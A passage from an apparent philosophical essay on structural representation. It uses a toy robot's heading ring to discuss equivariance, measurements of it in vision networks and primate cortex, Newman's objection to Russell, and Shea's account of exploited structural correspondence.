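Most of these definitions describe the format of a representation that already has content. Maley explicitly sets aside the question of what makes something a representation. He notes that a statue of Nikola Tesla in his office doesn't represent the room's temperature, although the statue's temperature probably rises and falls with it. Similarly, the map in the visual cortex might exist because short connections save energy. If later processing ignored the map's layout, the layout would carry no content, even if it closely matched the visual field. Artiga (2026) also leaves the question of content aside, but lists philosophers who use structural correspondence to answer it, including Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie, Andreas Bartels, and Karen Neander.

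In *Structural Representation and Surrogative Reasoning* (1991), Chris Swoyer asks why people can learn about one thing by reasoning about another, as when an engineer tests a model of a bridge or a traveller measures a route on a map. He answers that the pattern of relations in the representation matches the pattern in what it represents, so a conclusion about the first carries over to the second. If station B lies between A and C on an accurate map, a traveller can infer that she will pass B on the straight road from A to C. Swoyer's claim is of intermediate strength. It goes beyond describing a representation's format, since he holds that structure explains why the representation is useful, but it leaves open why the traveller's map is of this town.

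Robert Cummins goes further in *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes* (1996). He holds that a representation's content is the structure it is isomorphic to, regardless of how anyone uses it. He imagines a toy car with a pin that runs along a slot in a card. As the card moves, the bends in the slot steer the wheels, and the car gets through a maze if those bends match the bends in the passage. Cummins distinguishes the slot's content from its *target*, which is what the car is using it to represent on a given occasion. If someone puts the car in a different maze, the slot keeps its old content, but that content doesn't match the new target, and the car hits a wall. The distinction explains error without appealing to what usually causes a state. However, it requires a separate theory of targets, and much of what people ordinarily mean by "about" seems to belong to that theory.

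O'Brien and Opie developed a related view in *Notes Toward a Structuralist Theory of Mental Representation* (2004). They hold that second-order resemblance determines mental content. They require the relations among the vehicles to be physical, such as distance, voltage or strength of connection, so that content depends on features of the vehicles that can also cause behaviour. In the robot with the improved steering circuit, for example, the distance around the ring between two units would help determine what they represent and would also determine how far the robot turns.

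In *A Mark of the Mental* (2017), Neander adds second-order resemblance to her theory that a sensory state represents what its system has the function of responding to. One advantage of this combination is that it can cover a case that troubled David Hume, in which a person has seen every shade of blue except one. No object of the missing shade has ever caused a state in her, but the state for that shade can still fall between the states for neighbouring shades, just as a mark on a thermometer can stand for a temperature the room has never reached.

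## Equivariance, in which internal states change as the world changes

A town map can stay accurate without changing because the buildings it represents stay where they are. The robot's heading changes every time it turns, and its ring stays accurate only because the high voltage moves too. The ring therefore matches the headings in how they change as well as in how they are arranged. An encoding with this property is *equivariant*. The idea comes from the mathematics of symmetry.

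### Turns and their internal counterparts

The robot can make eight different turns, from 0 to 315 degrees clockwise in steps of 45, since a turn of 360 degrees has the same result as no turn at all. These turns form a *group*. A group is a set of transformations with a rule for combining any two of them into a third. According to the definition that Higgins, Racanière and Rezende (2022), in *Symmetry-Based Representations for Artificial and Biological General Intelligence*, give for neuroscientists, the rule must meet three conditions:

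- If one combines three transformations in a fixed order, it makes no difference which neighbouring pair one combines first.
- One transformation, the identity, changes nothing. For the robot this is the turn of 0 degrees.
- Every transformation has an inverse that undoes it. A turn of 270 degrees undoes a turn of 90.

To combine two of the robot's turns, one adds the degrees and subtracts 360 if the total is 360 or more. The order of the turns makes no difference here, but order does matter in some other groups. For example, a photograph might have a mark in its top left corner. If someone rotates the photograph a quarter turn clockwise and then flips it left to right, the mark ends up at the top left. If they flip it first and then rotate it, the mark ends up at the bottom right.

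The same group can *act* on different sets. The robot's turns act on its headings, because a 45-degree turn takes north to north-east, north-east to east and so on. They can also act on the units in the ring, if we let a 45-degree turn move the activity from each unit to the next, and from unit 8 back to unit 1. Equivariance is a relation between two such actions.

Let *x* be a heading and *g* a turn, so that *g*·*x* is the heading after the turn. Let *f* be the encoding, which takes each heading to the unit that goes high when the robot faces that way. It runs from the world to the vehicles, so *f*(north) is unit 1. Finally, let ρ(*g*) be the internal change that goes with the turn *g*. The encoding is equivariant if, for every heading and every turn,

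*f*(*g*·*x*) = ρ(*g*) *f*(*x*).

On the left, the robot turns and the sensors then encode its new heading. On the right, the sensors encode the old heading and the internal change then acts on the result. Suppose the robot faces north-east and turns 90 degrees:

| | Before | | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | north-east | → *g*: turn 90 degrees → | south-east |
| | ↓ *f* | | ↓ *f* |
| Ring | unit 2 | → ρ(*g*): move two places → | unit 4 |

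Two routes lead from north-east to unit 4 in this square: along the top and down the right side, or down the left side and along the bottom. Eight headings and eight turns give 64 such squares, and the condition requires the two routes to agree in all of them.

This is easier to achieve than it may seem. In *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) point out that an encoding has an internal counterpart for every change if one can work back from the vehicle to what it encodes. One works back to the old state of the world, applies the change and encodes the result:

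ρ(*g*) = *f* ∘ *g* ∘ *f*<sup>−1</sup>,

where the steps run from right to left. Suppose someone swaps the wires to units 3 and 7, so that unit 7 goes high at east and unit 3 at west. A turn of 45 degrees now moves the activity from unit 2 to unit 7, from 7 to 4, from 6 to 3 and from 3 to 8. The turn still has an internal counterpart, but "move one place along" no longer describes it, and a circuit that carried it out would need separate instructions for the odd cases.

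Lenc and Vedaldi conclude that the form of the internal change also matters. They want a single, simple function, such as a linear one, that works for every input. A critic could object that simplicity depends on how one describes the states, much as the scrambled thermometer preserved an order that someone had invented for it. One could reasonably answer that, in a physical system, simplicity can depend on how the parts are connected. If each unit in the ring can pass its activity to its neighbour, moving the activity one place along is simple for that ring, however anyone describes it.

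### Invariance and constant encodings

An encoding is *invariant* under a change if the internal state stays the same, so that ρ(*g*) does nothing and *f*(*g*·*x*) = *f*(*x*). Suppose the designer adds a gauge that sums the readings of all eight light sensors. As the robot turns, the light moves from sensor to sensor but the total stays the same, so the gauge is invariant under turns. The ring is invariant under changes in the lamp's brightness. Perceptual constancy, in which an estimate of height stays the same as an object recedes, is also invariance.

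One part of a system can therefore ignore a change that another part follows. Higgins and colleagues think this is important for any creature with many different tasks. Someone who only has to recognize a teapot can ignore which way it is facing, but someone who wants to pour from it can't. They recommend a series of equivariant stages with an invariant stage at the end, where one is needed. If *H* is equivariant and *F* is invariant, then

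*F*(*H*(*g*·*x*)) = *F*(*g*·*H*(*x*)) = *F*(*H*(*x*)),

so the final result ignores the change although the earlier stages kept it. If *H* were not equivariant, the final result would usually vary with the change, even though *F* is invariant.

A broken ring can also satisfy the definition. Suppose a fault keeps unit 3 high whichever way the robot faces. Every turn then corresponds to an internal change that does nothing, so the ring meets the condition perfectly. Sun (2026), in *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations*, therefore holds that we must also specify which changes make a difference inside the system. The changes that leave every internal state as it was form the *kernel* of the action. In the working ring, the kernel contains only the turn of 0 degrees, but in the broken ring it contains all eight turns.

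### When an internal counterpart can exist

Most real encodings lie between these extremes, because they give the same vehicle to some states of the world and different vehicles to others. Sun's condition for such cases is that states the encoder has merged must stay merged after the change. In symbols, an internal counterpart of *g* exists exactly when

*f*(*x*<sub>1</sub>) = *f*(*x*<sub>2</sub>) implies *f*(*g*·*x*<sub>1</sub>) = *f*(*g*·*x*<sub>2</sub>).

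This is because the internal change can depend only on the vehicle. If two headings shared a unit before a turn but had different units after it, the internal change would have to move activity from the shared unit to a different unit for each heading, and nothing in the ring could determine which.

Suppose the designer economizes and builds a robot with four units, A to D, each of which covers two neighbouring headings.

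| Active unit | Possible headings | After a 90-degree turn | After a 45-degree turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | north, north-east | east, south-east: B | north-east, east: A or B |
| B | east, south-east | south, south-west: C | south-east, south: B or C |
| C | south, south-west | west, north-west: D | south-west, west: C or D |
| D | west, north-west | north, north-east: A | north-west, north: D or A |

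A 90-degree turn corresponds to an internal change that moves activity from A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A. No such change corresponds to a 45-degree turn, because when unit A is active, the robot may be facing north, in which case A should stay active, or north-east, in which case B should take over. If all headings are equally common, any rule based only on the active unit will be right only half the time.

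The amount of information discarded does not explain the four-unit robot's failure, because another robot can also retain only 2 of the 3 bits and still have an internal counterpart for every turn. Its four units each cover two opposite headings, so north shares a unit with south, north-east with south-west, and so on. After a 45-degree turn, north and south become north-east and south-west, which again share a unit. The active unit and the turn therefore determine which unit should be active next, even though the units do not distinguish north from south.

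A change therefore causes trouble when it depends on information the encoder has discarded. Sun found the same thing in trained linear encoders. The more discarded information a change mixed back into what the encoder kept, the less successful the best internal counterpart tended to be (rank correlation −0.968). The number of dimensions the encoder kept was less strongly correlated with success (0.502). These are controlled cases, however, and Sun reports that large vision networks did much worse than the formula behind them predicted.

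If internal counterparts exist for all the turns, they automatically combine as the turns do. To see this, apply the counterpart of *g*<sub>1</sub> and then that of *g*<sub>2</sub>:

ρ(*g*<sub>2</sub>) ρ(*g*<sub>1</sub>) *f*(*x*) = ρ(*g*<sub>2</sub>) *f*(*g*<sub>1</sub>·*x*) = *f*(*g*<sub>2</sub>·*g*<sub>1</sub>·*x*).

So applying the internal change for a 90-degree rotation twice must have the same effect as applying the change for a 180-degree rotation once. If a researcher estimates both changes from data and the results don't agree in this way, either the estimates are wrong or the rotations have no exact internal counterparts.

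### Computing a change without observing it

Suppose the original robot, with its eight units, is facing north-east when someone switches off the lamp. Unit 2 stays high because the ring holds its last state. The robot then turns 90 degrees, its wheel counter registers the turn, and a circuit moves the activity two places along the ring. Unit 4 is now high and the robot faces south-east, although no light has reached a sensor since the turn began. The robot could also run the same circuit with its wheels still, to find out which way it would face after a turn. A person who mentally rotates a solid object to see whether it matches another may be doing something similar.

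A static map contains the information needed for such predictions, but something else has to use it, as a navigator does when moving a pencil across a paper chart. A system with a mechanism for ρ(*g*) can move its own marker. The result will be right without a new observation as long as the mechanism works and the system estimates the turn correctly.

Equivariance alone does not give a system this ability. The robot without a wheel counter is also equivariant while the lamp is on, because its sensors reset the ring after every turn. In that robot, ρ(*g*) describes how the active unit changes, but no circuit performs ρ(*g*). The two steering circuits differed in a similar way, since only one depended on the order of the units. Philosophers who think that a correspondence contributes to content only if the system exploits it should look for a mechanism that performs ρ(*g*), not just a pattern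 that ρ(*g*) describes.

A system that relies on its own calculations also accumulates errors. Sun gives a bound on how fast this can happen. Suppose each step adds an error of at most ε, and the change multiplies the difference between two states by at most *L*. The error after *n* steps then satisfies

*E*<sub>*n*</sub> ≤ ε + *L* *E*<sub>*n*−1</sub>.

Turning two headings by the same amount doesn't change the angle between them, so for the robot *L* = 1 and the error after *n* turns is at most *n*ε. If the wheel counter misses 2 degrees of every turn, the robot's estimate will be off by 24 degrees after twelve turns. That is more than halfway to the next heading, so the robot needs to look at the lamp again. If *L* is below 1, old errors shrink as new ones arrive, and the total error never exceeds ε/(1 − *L*).

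### Measurements in vision networks

Anyone can read the robot's internal changes off its wiring diagram, but researchers have to estimate those of a trained network with thousands of units. Lenc and Vedaldi took many images, transformed each one, and fitted a map that predicted the transformed image's features from the original's. Features here are the list of numbers a system uses to encode an image.

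Lenc and Vedaldi began with a hand-designed encoding called HOG, which divides an image into cells and records how strongly the edges in each cell run in various directions. Flipping the image left to right changes the encoding by an exact rule. The cells swap places from left to right, and within each cell the entries for mirror-image directions swap too. A 45-degree rotation has no exact rule, so they fitted an approximate one to 1,000 images and tested it on 1,000 others. An unrestricted linear fit, with about a million adjustable numbers, did badly on the new images. A fit in which each predicted feature could depend on only a few of the original ones did much better, as one would expect if rotating the image mostly moves local features around in the encoding.

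Lenc and Vedaldi also applied the method to convolutional networks, which run the same small filters over every part of an image. Apart from effects at the edges, these networks are equivariant under shifts by design, because moving the image moves the filters' responses with it. They reported that most layers also responded to flips, rotations and changes of scale in ways a simple linear map could predict.

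Such a fit can fail because the encoder has merged states that the change separates, or because the researchers considered too narrow a range of maps. In Sun's example, the encoder keeps a number *u* and the changed state depends on *u*<sup>2</sup>. The encoder has lost no information, but no linear map can produce the changed state from *u*.

*Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters, 2026) presents a way to test for equivariance without fitting a map. Since every rotation has an inverse, an equivariant network's states for an image and for its rotated copy must determine each other exactly. The paper tests this idea on all 65,536 possible four-by-four grids of black or white squares. The Laplacian filter, which treats all four sides of a point alike, scored 1 at every quarter turn, meaning that its outputs before and after the rotation determined each other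 exactly. The Sobel-X filter, which responds to differences in brightness between left and right, scored about 0.2 for rotations of 90 and 270 degrees but 1 for 180 degrees, which only reverses the sign of its output. A measure that required the output to rotate in the same way as the image would have counted this reversal as a large error.

A perfect score does not prove that a system is equivariant in a useful sense, since the robot with two swapped wires would also get one. The score also becomes meaningless for large encodings. If nearly every image has its own internal state, the two members of each pair will seem to determine each other even after the pairs are shuffled. For real networks, Schlesinger and colleagues therefore compare patterns of similarity. The internal states for two images should be as similar to each other as the internal states for their rotated copies. This is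 a second-order match, like the one Shepard and Chipman looked for in judgements of the shapes of US states.

They compared this measure with an older one on four networks that took point clouds as input. The older measure estimates how far a network's output after a small rotation differs from what an assumed rule predicts. On both measures, a lower number is supposed to mean that a network is more equivariant.

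| Network | Older measure | Mismatch in similarity pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Equivariant by design | 0.9999 | 0.0000 |
| Trained on rotated examples | 0.3702 | 0.0087 |
| Trained without rotated examples | 0.6413 | 0.0425 |
| Untrained | 0.2518 | 0.4601 |

The older measure ranks the untrained network as the most equivariant and the network that is equivariant by design as the least. Like the ring with the stuck unit, the untrained network hardly responded to its input, so rotating the input made little difference to its output. On the new measure, training on rotated examples usually made networks more equivariant in tasks ranging from recognizing objects to predicting fluid flow, but not when the task was adding colour to pictures.

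Sun studied hues, which form a circle as the robot's headings do. Sun drew shapes in hues from all round the circle and recorded the activity in trained vision networks. As the hue goes round the circle, the network's state traces a closed loop, called an *orbit*. Any such loop is a sum of *harmonics*, one that goes round once for each turn of the hue, one that goes round twice, and so on. The first two harmonics accounted for 84 to 88 per cent of the orbit's energy, a measure of how far the state moves from the centre of the loop. These two harmonics also lay in nearly the same planes for every shape.

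Changing the hue by an angle Δ therefore approximately rotates the internal state by Δ in one plane and by 2Δ in another. The second harmonic alone can't distinguish opposite hues, because a 180-degree change in hue rotates that part of the state by 360 degrees, back to where it began. The second four-unit robot merges opposite headings in the same way. Using both harmonics, a small device that Sun attached to a network could read the hues of unfamiliar shapes with a median error of 3.4 degrees.

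Sun also tested the merging condition directly, by taking pairs of images that gave almost the same output from a network and changing the hue of both images by the same amount. If exact internal counterparts existed, all the pairs would still have given almost the same output. Between 25 and 46 per cent did, compared with 1 per cent expected by chance. When Sun blurred the images instead, 58 to 82 per cent did. So the internal counterparts exist, but they are only approximate. They are also harder to capture in later layers. In an early layer of one network, the best linear map for a change of hue removed about 60 per cent of the error that would result from leaving the state unchanged, but in the last layer tested it removed only about 10 per cent.

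Much of the structure was there before training, so finding it in the trained networks does not show that they learned the colour circle. On the same test of how well the orbit kept its form, an untrained network scored 0.976 and a trained one 0.868. The red, green and blue values in an image already trace a loop when its hue changes, so a network that did little to those values would also have a loop inside it, without having learned anything about colour.

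Another of Sun's controls shows that a geometrical score can mislead. Sun compared a random rotation of a network's states, which had nothing to do with hue, with maps fitted to the data. The random rotation got the best score on one standard measure at 15 of the 42 places tested. Yet when Sun applied it at those places, the later layers produced worse results than they did with the state left unchanged. Sun's paper is a single-author preprint, so its exact figures need confirmation, but this result is a good reason to judge a supposed internal counterpart by its effect on the rest of the system.

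### Measurements in visual cortex

Higgins and colleagues review suggestive evidence of equivariance in the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the pathway that primates use to recognize objects by sight. In 2017, Le Chang and Doris Tsao recorded from cells there that respond to faces. Each cell's firing rose steadily as a face changed in one particular respect and stayed the same as it changed in others. Such cells could track different changes separately. But the result does not show that turning an object transforms the internal state in the same way from every starting view, as equivariance requires.

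Jagadeesh, Xiao and Livingstone (2024), in *Assessing equivariance in visual neural representations*, tested this for rotation. They made pictures of 20 objects, each from 50 viewpoints spread evenly over a sphere, and showed them to a monkey while recording from 29 neurons. The three-dimensional rotation from one viewpoint to another is known exactly. If the neurons are equivariant, there should be a three-dimensional summary of their activity in which the same rotation turns the response to the first view into the response to the second.

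In the three dimensions along which the activity varied most, the known rotations predicted responses no better than when the researchers shuffled the views. A computer search for the best summary of each object's responses found one that beat chance, but it was no more equivariant than a late layer of a standard vision network, and less equivariant than the network's early layers or the pictures' pixels. Jagadeesh and colleagues conclude that equivariant recognition probably doesn't take place in this part of the brain. They studied one monkey and 29 neurons, so a larger sample might show something they missed, but their comparison with the pixels is valuable whatever the sample size.

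Inferotemporal cortex could give a weak result for equivariance and still not be invariant, because it may contain information about how an image has changed in a form that no simple rotation describes. *Contrastive-Equivariant Self-Supervised Learning Improves Alignment with Primate Visual Area IT* (2024) reports that networks predict the responses of macaque inferotemporal cells better if their training encourages them to preserve this kind of information.

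*Emergent Geometry in Neural Representations of the Visual World* (Storan, Karantzas and colleagues, 2024) came to a more positive conclusion about V4, an earlier area on the same pathway. The researchers experimented on a "digital twin", a computer model of V4 neurons, and found equivariant codes for rotating objects and textures. A decoder trained to read the orientation of one texture from the model's activity could also read the orientation of new ones. This is hard to explain by the input alone, since two textures with the same orientation can have their light and dark patches in different places. However, the evidence comes from a model, which may be more orderly than the neurons it imitates.

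These studies suggest interpreting any measurement of equivariance by comparing it with the same measurement on the input and on an untrained system. When a camera rotates, the image on its sensor rotates too, so a system that only copied the image would also be equivariant. *Calcium imaging data for "Equivariant neuronal populations enable simultaneous tuning and invariance"* (Hoeller, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) contains recordings that would allow this comparison in mice, with responses from several visual areas to 92 objects at 15 orientations each.

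An inherited correspondence can still contribute to content. A photograph, for example, gets all its structure from the light and is still a good representation. But as with the map in the visual cortex, the structure alone is not evidence that anything uses it.

### Learning the structure by acting

The designer knew about turns when she built the ring. An animal or a network without a designer would have to discover which changes in its inputs belong together, and several researchers have argued that it can do so by moving. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré proposed this in *Science and Hypothesis* (1902). He imagined a sphere, half blue and half red, that turns its blue half away from the viewer and its red half into view. He then imagined a round vessel of blue liquid that turns red in a chemical reaction. The viewer sees blue and then red in both cases, but moving can bring back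 the blue only in the first, where the viewer can walk round the sphere. Poincaré thought that we learn to call a change a change of *position* because our own movements can undo it.

The robot could draw the same distinction. Suppose it faces north and someone moves the lamp round to the north-east. The light moves from sensor 1 to sensor 8, and the robot can bring it back to sensor 1 by turning 45 degrees. If someone dims the lamp, no turn restores the old readings. The robot can undo only changes in the lamp's direction, and the turns that undo them form a group. Poincaré held that geometry is the study of such a group, and that a creature that had never moved could have no geometry.

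In 2003, David Philipona, Kevin O'Regan and Jean-Pierre Nadal turned this idea into a procedure in *Is There Something Out There?* Their simulated organism had no information about what its sensors measured or what its motor commands did. It counted the number of independent ways in which its sensory inputs could vary when only its body moved (*p*), when only the environment changed (*e*), and when both did (*b*). A change that the body can undo appears in both of the first two counts but only once in the third, so the number of independent changes of this kind is

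*d* = *p* + *e* − *b*.

For the robot, turning on the spot varies the readings in one way, so *p* = 1. If the lamp can move round the robot and also get brighter or dimmer, *e* = 2. When the robot and the lamp both change, the readings still depend only on the angle between them and the brightness, so *b* = 2. Then *d* = 1 + 2 − 2 = 1, which is correct because the robot can turn in only one way. The formula excludes brightness, although no one specified that it should. For a body that moves freely in ordinary space, the answer should be 6, three for position and three for orientation. The procedure recovered the right number in simulation. It needs impressively little information, but it gives only the number of kinds of movement, not the location of anything. The organism also needs periods in which it keeps still and periods in which its surroundings do.

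Brightness and direction also illustrate what Higgins and colleagues call *symmetry-based disentanglement*. Turning the robot and dimming the lamp are independent changes, and doing them in either order gives the same result. An encoding is disentangled if it has a separate part for each change, so that turning affects only the first part and dimming only the second. The ring and the gauge together form such an encoding. Under this definition, each part can span several units or dimensions.

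Many researchers have tried to train networks to find encodings like this from unlabelled images. Higgins and colleagues accept a proof that no method can do this in general without some built-in preference for one encoding over another. They add that the methods work fairly well in practice because the networks and the data introduce such preferences, but that the resulting encodings often fail to capture that a full turn leads back to the start.

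Hugo Caselles-Dupré, Michael Garcia Ortiz and David Filliat (2019) gave a related argument in *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning Requires Interaction with Environments*. The definition concerns how an encoding changes when the world changes, and a collection of still observations contains no changes. If a learner has only eight cards, each listing the sensor readings for one of the robot's headings, it can only guess the order of the headings, perhaps by assuming that similar readings are one turn apart. A world in which the same readings followed one another in a different order would produce the same cards, and an encoding that suited the first world would be wrong for the second. The learner needs to see the readings before and after a change, and to know which change took place. Someone else could supply these records, but an agent that acts produces them for itself,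 with its own commands as labels.

An agent can use its commands to keep track of its own movements, but much of what it has to represent is outside its control. *Learning Geometric Representations of Objects via Interaction* (Reichlin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2023) shows how an agent could also learn where an object is. The agent moves around a space containing one object and receives observations such as images. It knows the size and direction of each movement *a* it makes, but it isn't told where it or the object is, or how the object moves when pushed. The main assumptions are that the object moves only if the agent touches it, and that the agent can reach every place where the object might be.

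The agent learns an encoding with one part for its own position, *z*<sub>agent</sub>, and one for the object's, *z*<sub>object</sub>. The encoding has to meet three conditions:

1. A movement *a* changes *z*<sub>agent</sub> to *z*<sub>agent</sub> + *a*, so the first part is equivariant.
2. Different states of the scene have different encodings.
3. In every movement, either *z*<sub>object</sub> stays the same or it lay on the line from *z*<sub>agent</sub> to *z*<sub>agent</sub> + *a*.

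Reichlin and colleagues prove that any encoding that meets these conditions gives the true positions of the agent and the object, apart from a constant shift *h* that is the same for both.

This works for the agent because when it moves 3 metres east, its true position and its encoded position both change by 3 metres east, so the difference between them stays the same. The agent has to find the object, however, by bumping into it. If the agent starts at (0, 0), moves 4 metres east, and sees the object jump, the object must have been somewhere on that path. In another trial, with the object in the same starting place, the agent starts at (2, −3), moves 6 metres north, and sees the object jump again. Only the point (2, 0) lies on both paths, so the object must have been there.

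In practice nobody tells the agent when it has touched the object, so the researchers train another network on the observations and treat a large change in that network's state as a sign of contact. Their encodings recovered the layout of the scene better than a leading computer-vision method that picks out key points in images. The positions of these points in an image need not correspond simply to positions in the room.

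The theorem is about an ideal learner that starts with a great deal of information. Each command already comes as a distance and a direction, so the labels contain the geometry of the space, whereas Poincaré's viewer and Philipona's organism had to work out even that their movements formed a group. The theorem shows how the agent can extend this geometry to an object it does not control, using the places where its own path and the object meet. The shift *h* remains unknown, because an encoding that placed both the agent and the object 5 metres too far east would fit every movement and collision just as well.

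## Why structure alone does not pick out an object, and what does

The robot's ring leaves open a question similar to the one about the shift *h* in Reichlin and colleagues' theorem. Suppose a visitor finds the robot switched off and wants to work out which of its eight units stands for which heading. She can see that the units form a ring, and she knows that the headings do too, but she has no copy of the designer's table and can't trace the wires from the sensors.

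### Counting the pairings

If the visitor requires only that each unit have its own heading, she can choose any of eight headings for unit 1, any of the remaining seven for unit 2, and so on. That gives 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 40,320 pairings. The structure of the ring excludes nearly all of them. If neighbouring units must have neighbouring headings, she still has eight choices for unit 1 but only two for unit 2, and the remaining headings then follow. This leaves 8 × 2 = 16 pairings, half of them running clockwise and half anticlockwise. If she also learns that a clockwise turn moves the activity from each unit to the one with the next number, she can discard the anticlockwise half.

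Structure cannot rule out any of the eight remaining pairings, because they differ only in where they start, and rotating all the headings by the same amount changes none of the relations among them. She needs an *anchor*, a causal link between one vehicle and one item in the world that rules out alternatives the structure leaves open. For example, she might find the wire to unit 3 and establish that facing east makes the unit go high.

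| What the pairing must preserve | Pairings without an anchor | Pairings with one anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing except one heading per unit | 40,320 | 5,040 |
| Neighbours | 16 | 2 |
| Neighbours and the direction of turning | 8 | 1 |

The two pairings in the middle row are mirror images, which match at east and west but swap north and south. A second anchor at west would not help her choose between them, but one at any other heading would. Without using structure, she would need seven anchors, which would leave only one heading for the last unit.

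Picking one pairing out of 40,320 takes log<sub>2</sub> 40,320, or about 15.3, bits of information. If we assume, as the visitor did, that the units stand for headings, the ring's structure supplies about 12.3 of these bits and the anchor supplies the other 3. But the structure alone doesn't determine that the units stand for headings, because the ring matches other things too. Suppose the factory has a clock that divides the working day into eight hours. Its hand jumps to the next mark every hour and goes from the eighth mark back to the first. The hours then form a ring with a direction, and the units match them in eight ways, just as they match the headings. The ring also matches any eight people who could sit round a table so that each knows only the two people beside them.

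### Newman's objection

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman showed that this difficulty is completely general. He was criticizing *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), in which Bertrand Russell argued that we can know only the structure of the world beyond our experience. Russell reasoned that when we hear notes of different pitch, different stimuli must have reached our ears. The stimuli must therefore form a series that matches the series of notes, although we cannot know what they are like in themselves. Newman compared such knowledge to what a blind man could learn about a picture from a description.

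Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, illustrates sameness of structure with a drawing that has a dot for each person in a group and a line joining the dots of any two who know each other. His argument then needs only four steps:

1. Take any structure, such as the pattern of dots and lines in a drawing, and call it W.
2. Take any collection with as many members as the drawing has dots, and pair its members with the dots in any way at all.
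3. Let R be the relation that holds between two members whenever a line joins their dots.
4. With respect to R, the collection has the structure W.

This method can give any eight objects on a desk the structure of the robot's ring. It also works for a larger collection, since one can leave the extra objects out of the pairing. So saying only that *there is* a relation that gives the world the structure W tells us nothing except how many things the world contains.

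A defender of Russell could reply that R is only a list of pairs, and that Russell meant a real relation. Newman answered with an example of four events, which he named *a*, α, β and γ. Suppose a structure requires a relation that connects *a* with each of the other three and connects no other pair. The relation "has a name from a different alphabet" does this, and although it is silly, it is more than a list. The defender must now say that the relation has to be *important* as well as real. But on Russell's theory we know only which things such relations connect, so we can't compare their importance. Newman thought it absurd to treat importance as one of the basic qualities of the world. He concluded that Russell had to accept that we know at least one relation directly, such as the relation between events that happen next to each other in space and time.

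Russell agreed almost at once. *Neurophenomenal structuralism* (Lyre, 2022) quotes a letter from that April in which Russell wrote that he "had not really intended to say what in fact I did say". He explained that he had always assumed our experiences and the events outside them belong to one continuous space and time. According to *Is Structure Not Enough* (Votsis), few other people noticed the argument until William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman revived it in 1985.

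Newman raised two problems with this repair. People learn what it is for events to be next to each other from pairs of their own experiences, and they would have to extend that idea to the insides of atoms. Also, if we can know one thing about the outside world that is not structural, an opponent may ask why we cannot know others.

Lyre thinks that brains face a version of the same problem, since receptors turn light, pressure and chemicals alike into nerve impulses. He proposes that relations of space and time are an exception. If something touches a person's arm in one place and then another, two separate nerve fibres respond in that order, so the same relation of before and after holds between the impulses as between the touches. This is convincing for time, but less so for space, because fibres can be separate without keeping the arrangement of the places they come from. Even a shared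 order in time is compatible with many domains. The robot's units go high one after another as the robot turns, but their order also matches the order of the hours.

Newman's objection affects theories of knowledge more than theories of content. *A Relational Response to Newman's Objection to Russell's Causal Theory of Perception* extends it to all causal theories of perception. But a theory of content can appeal to relations that the system knows nothing about. If "one step clockwise from" is a natural relation and "has a name from a different alphabet" is not, that difference can help determine what the robot's unit 3 represents. Maley's requirement that an analog representation preserve a natural order is a restriction of this kind. It rules out Newman's invented relations, but the hours of a clock also have a natural order, so it does not determine whether the units represent hours or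 headings.

### Putting the structure to use

Lyre imagines that a pattern in a person's brain happens to have the same structure as the floor of a crater on the moon. Nobody would conclude that the pattern represents the crater, Lyre argues, because the person has never been there and has never used the resemblance for anything. Most philosophers who base content on structure have developed the point about use. They say that a system must *exploit* a structural correspondence, meaning that the correspondence must help explain how the system succeeds at some task.

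Shea's version is one of the strictest. As Artiga, in *Understanding Structural Representations*, sets it out, a system has a structural representation if:

1. relations among its vehicles correspond to relations among items in the world;
2. some component of the system is sensitive to the relations among the vehicles, so that they make a difference to later processing or behaviour;
3. the correspondence and this sensitivity together explain how the system performs a task.

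Suppose a creature has three neurons that fire for red, orange and yellow and lie in that order in its brain. If each neuron only triggers its own response, their order has no effect on what the creature does. But suppose that what the creature learns about one colour spreads to nearby neurons. After finding that red berries are good to eat, it tries orange ones sooner than yellow ones. If berries of similar colours tend to be similarly nutritious, the order of the neurons helps explain why the creature eats well, and by Shea's conditions the creature exploits that order.

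These conditions answer Newman's objection better than simply preferring natural relations does. A relation that someone has merely listed, or built from the names of things, has no effect on a later circuit, so it fails the second condition. A relation in the world counts only if it helps to explain success. Which relations are important therefore depends on how the system works and what its task is, rather than on anyone's judgment.

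In 2017 Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski suggested a way to check for exploitation, and Shea has a similar one. In Artiga's formulation, a system probably exploits a correspondence between two sets of relations if it succeeds more often the closer the correspondence is. To apply this test to the robot, suppose it remembers which unit was high when it last faced a charging point. To face the charging point again, it counts the places round the ring from the active unit to the remembered one and turns clockwise by that many steps, without checking its sensors on the way. It could start from any of 8 headings, and the charging point could be at any of the other 7, so it has 56 turns to get right. The table shows how it would do with different wiring between the sensors and the ring. The middle column gives the number of 45-degree clockwise turns, out of eight, that still move the activity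 one place along.

| Wiring | Steps preserved | Correct turns |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 of 8 | 56 of 56 |
| Wires to units 3 and 4 swapped | 5 of 8 | 30 of 56 |
| Wires to units 3 and 4 swapped, and to 7 and 8 | 2 of 8 | 16 of 56 |
| Whole ring reversed | 0 of 8 | 8 of 56 |
| Whole ring shifted two places | 8 of 8 | 56 of 56 |

Success falls as the match gets worse, so the robot passes the test. If the robot instead turned until the remembered unit went high, it would make all 56 turns correctly with any of these wirings and so fail the test. The reversed ring keeps every pair of neighbours together, yet the robot turns the wrong way unless the charging point is directly behind it. The robot therefore exploits the relation "one step clockwise from" and not merely "next to", which reduces the visitor's 16 pairings to 8.

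The test also suggests an account of error. When someone swaps the wires to units 3 and 4, the ring misrepresents how east and south-east lie in relation to the other headings. The error is this mismatch between the ring and the headings. It usually leads to failure, but either can occur without the other. The robot still makes 30 turns correctly, because they involve neither of the misplaced headings, and a robot with perfect wiring could miss the charging point by slipping on oil.

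The ring also needs a domain to match before it can be in error. The faulty ring would perfectly match a clock with two of its hours swapped, so calling it wrong assumes that the robot uses it for headings.

Gładziejewski (2015), in *Explaining Cognitive Phenomena with Internal Representations*, requires more than a match that affects success. He counts a mechanism as representational if it contains something that resembles its object in structure, guides action, can work when cut off from its object, and allows the system to detect its own errors. He considers these conditions jointly sufficient but does not claim that each is necessary. The robot could meet the last condition if it looked for the charging point at the end of each turn and registered when it was missing.

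### Whether use brings causes back in

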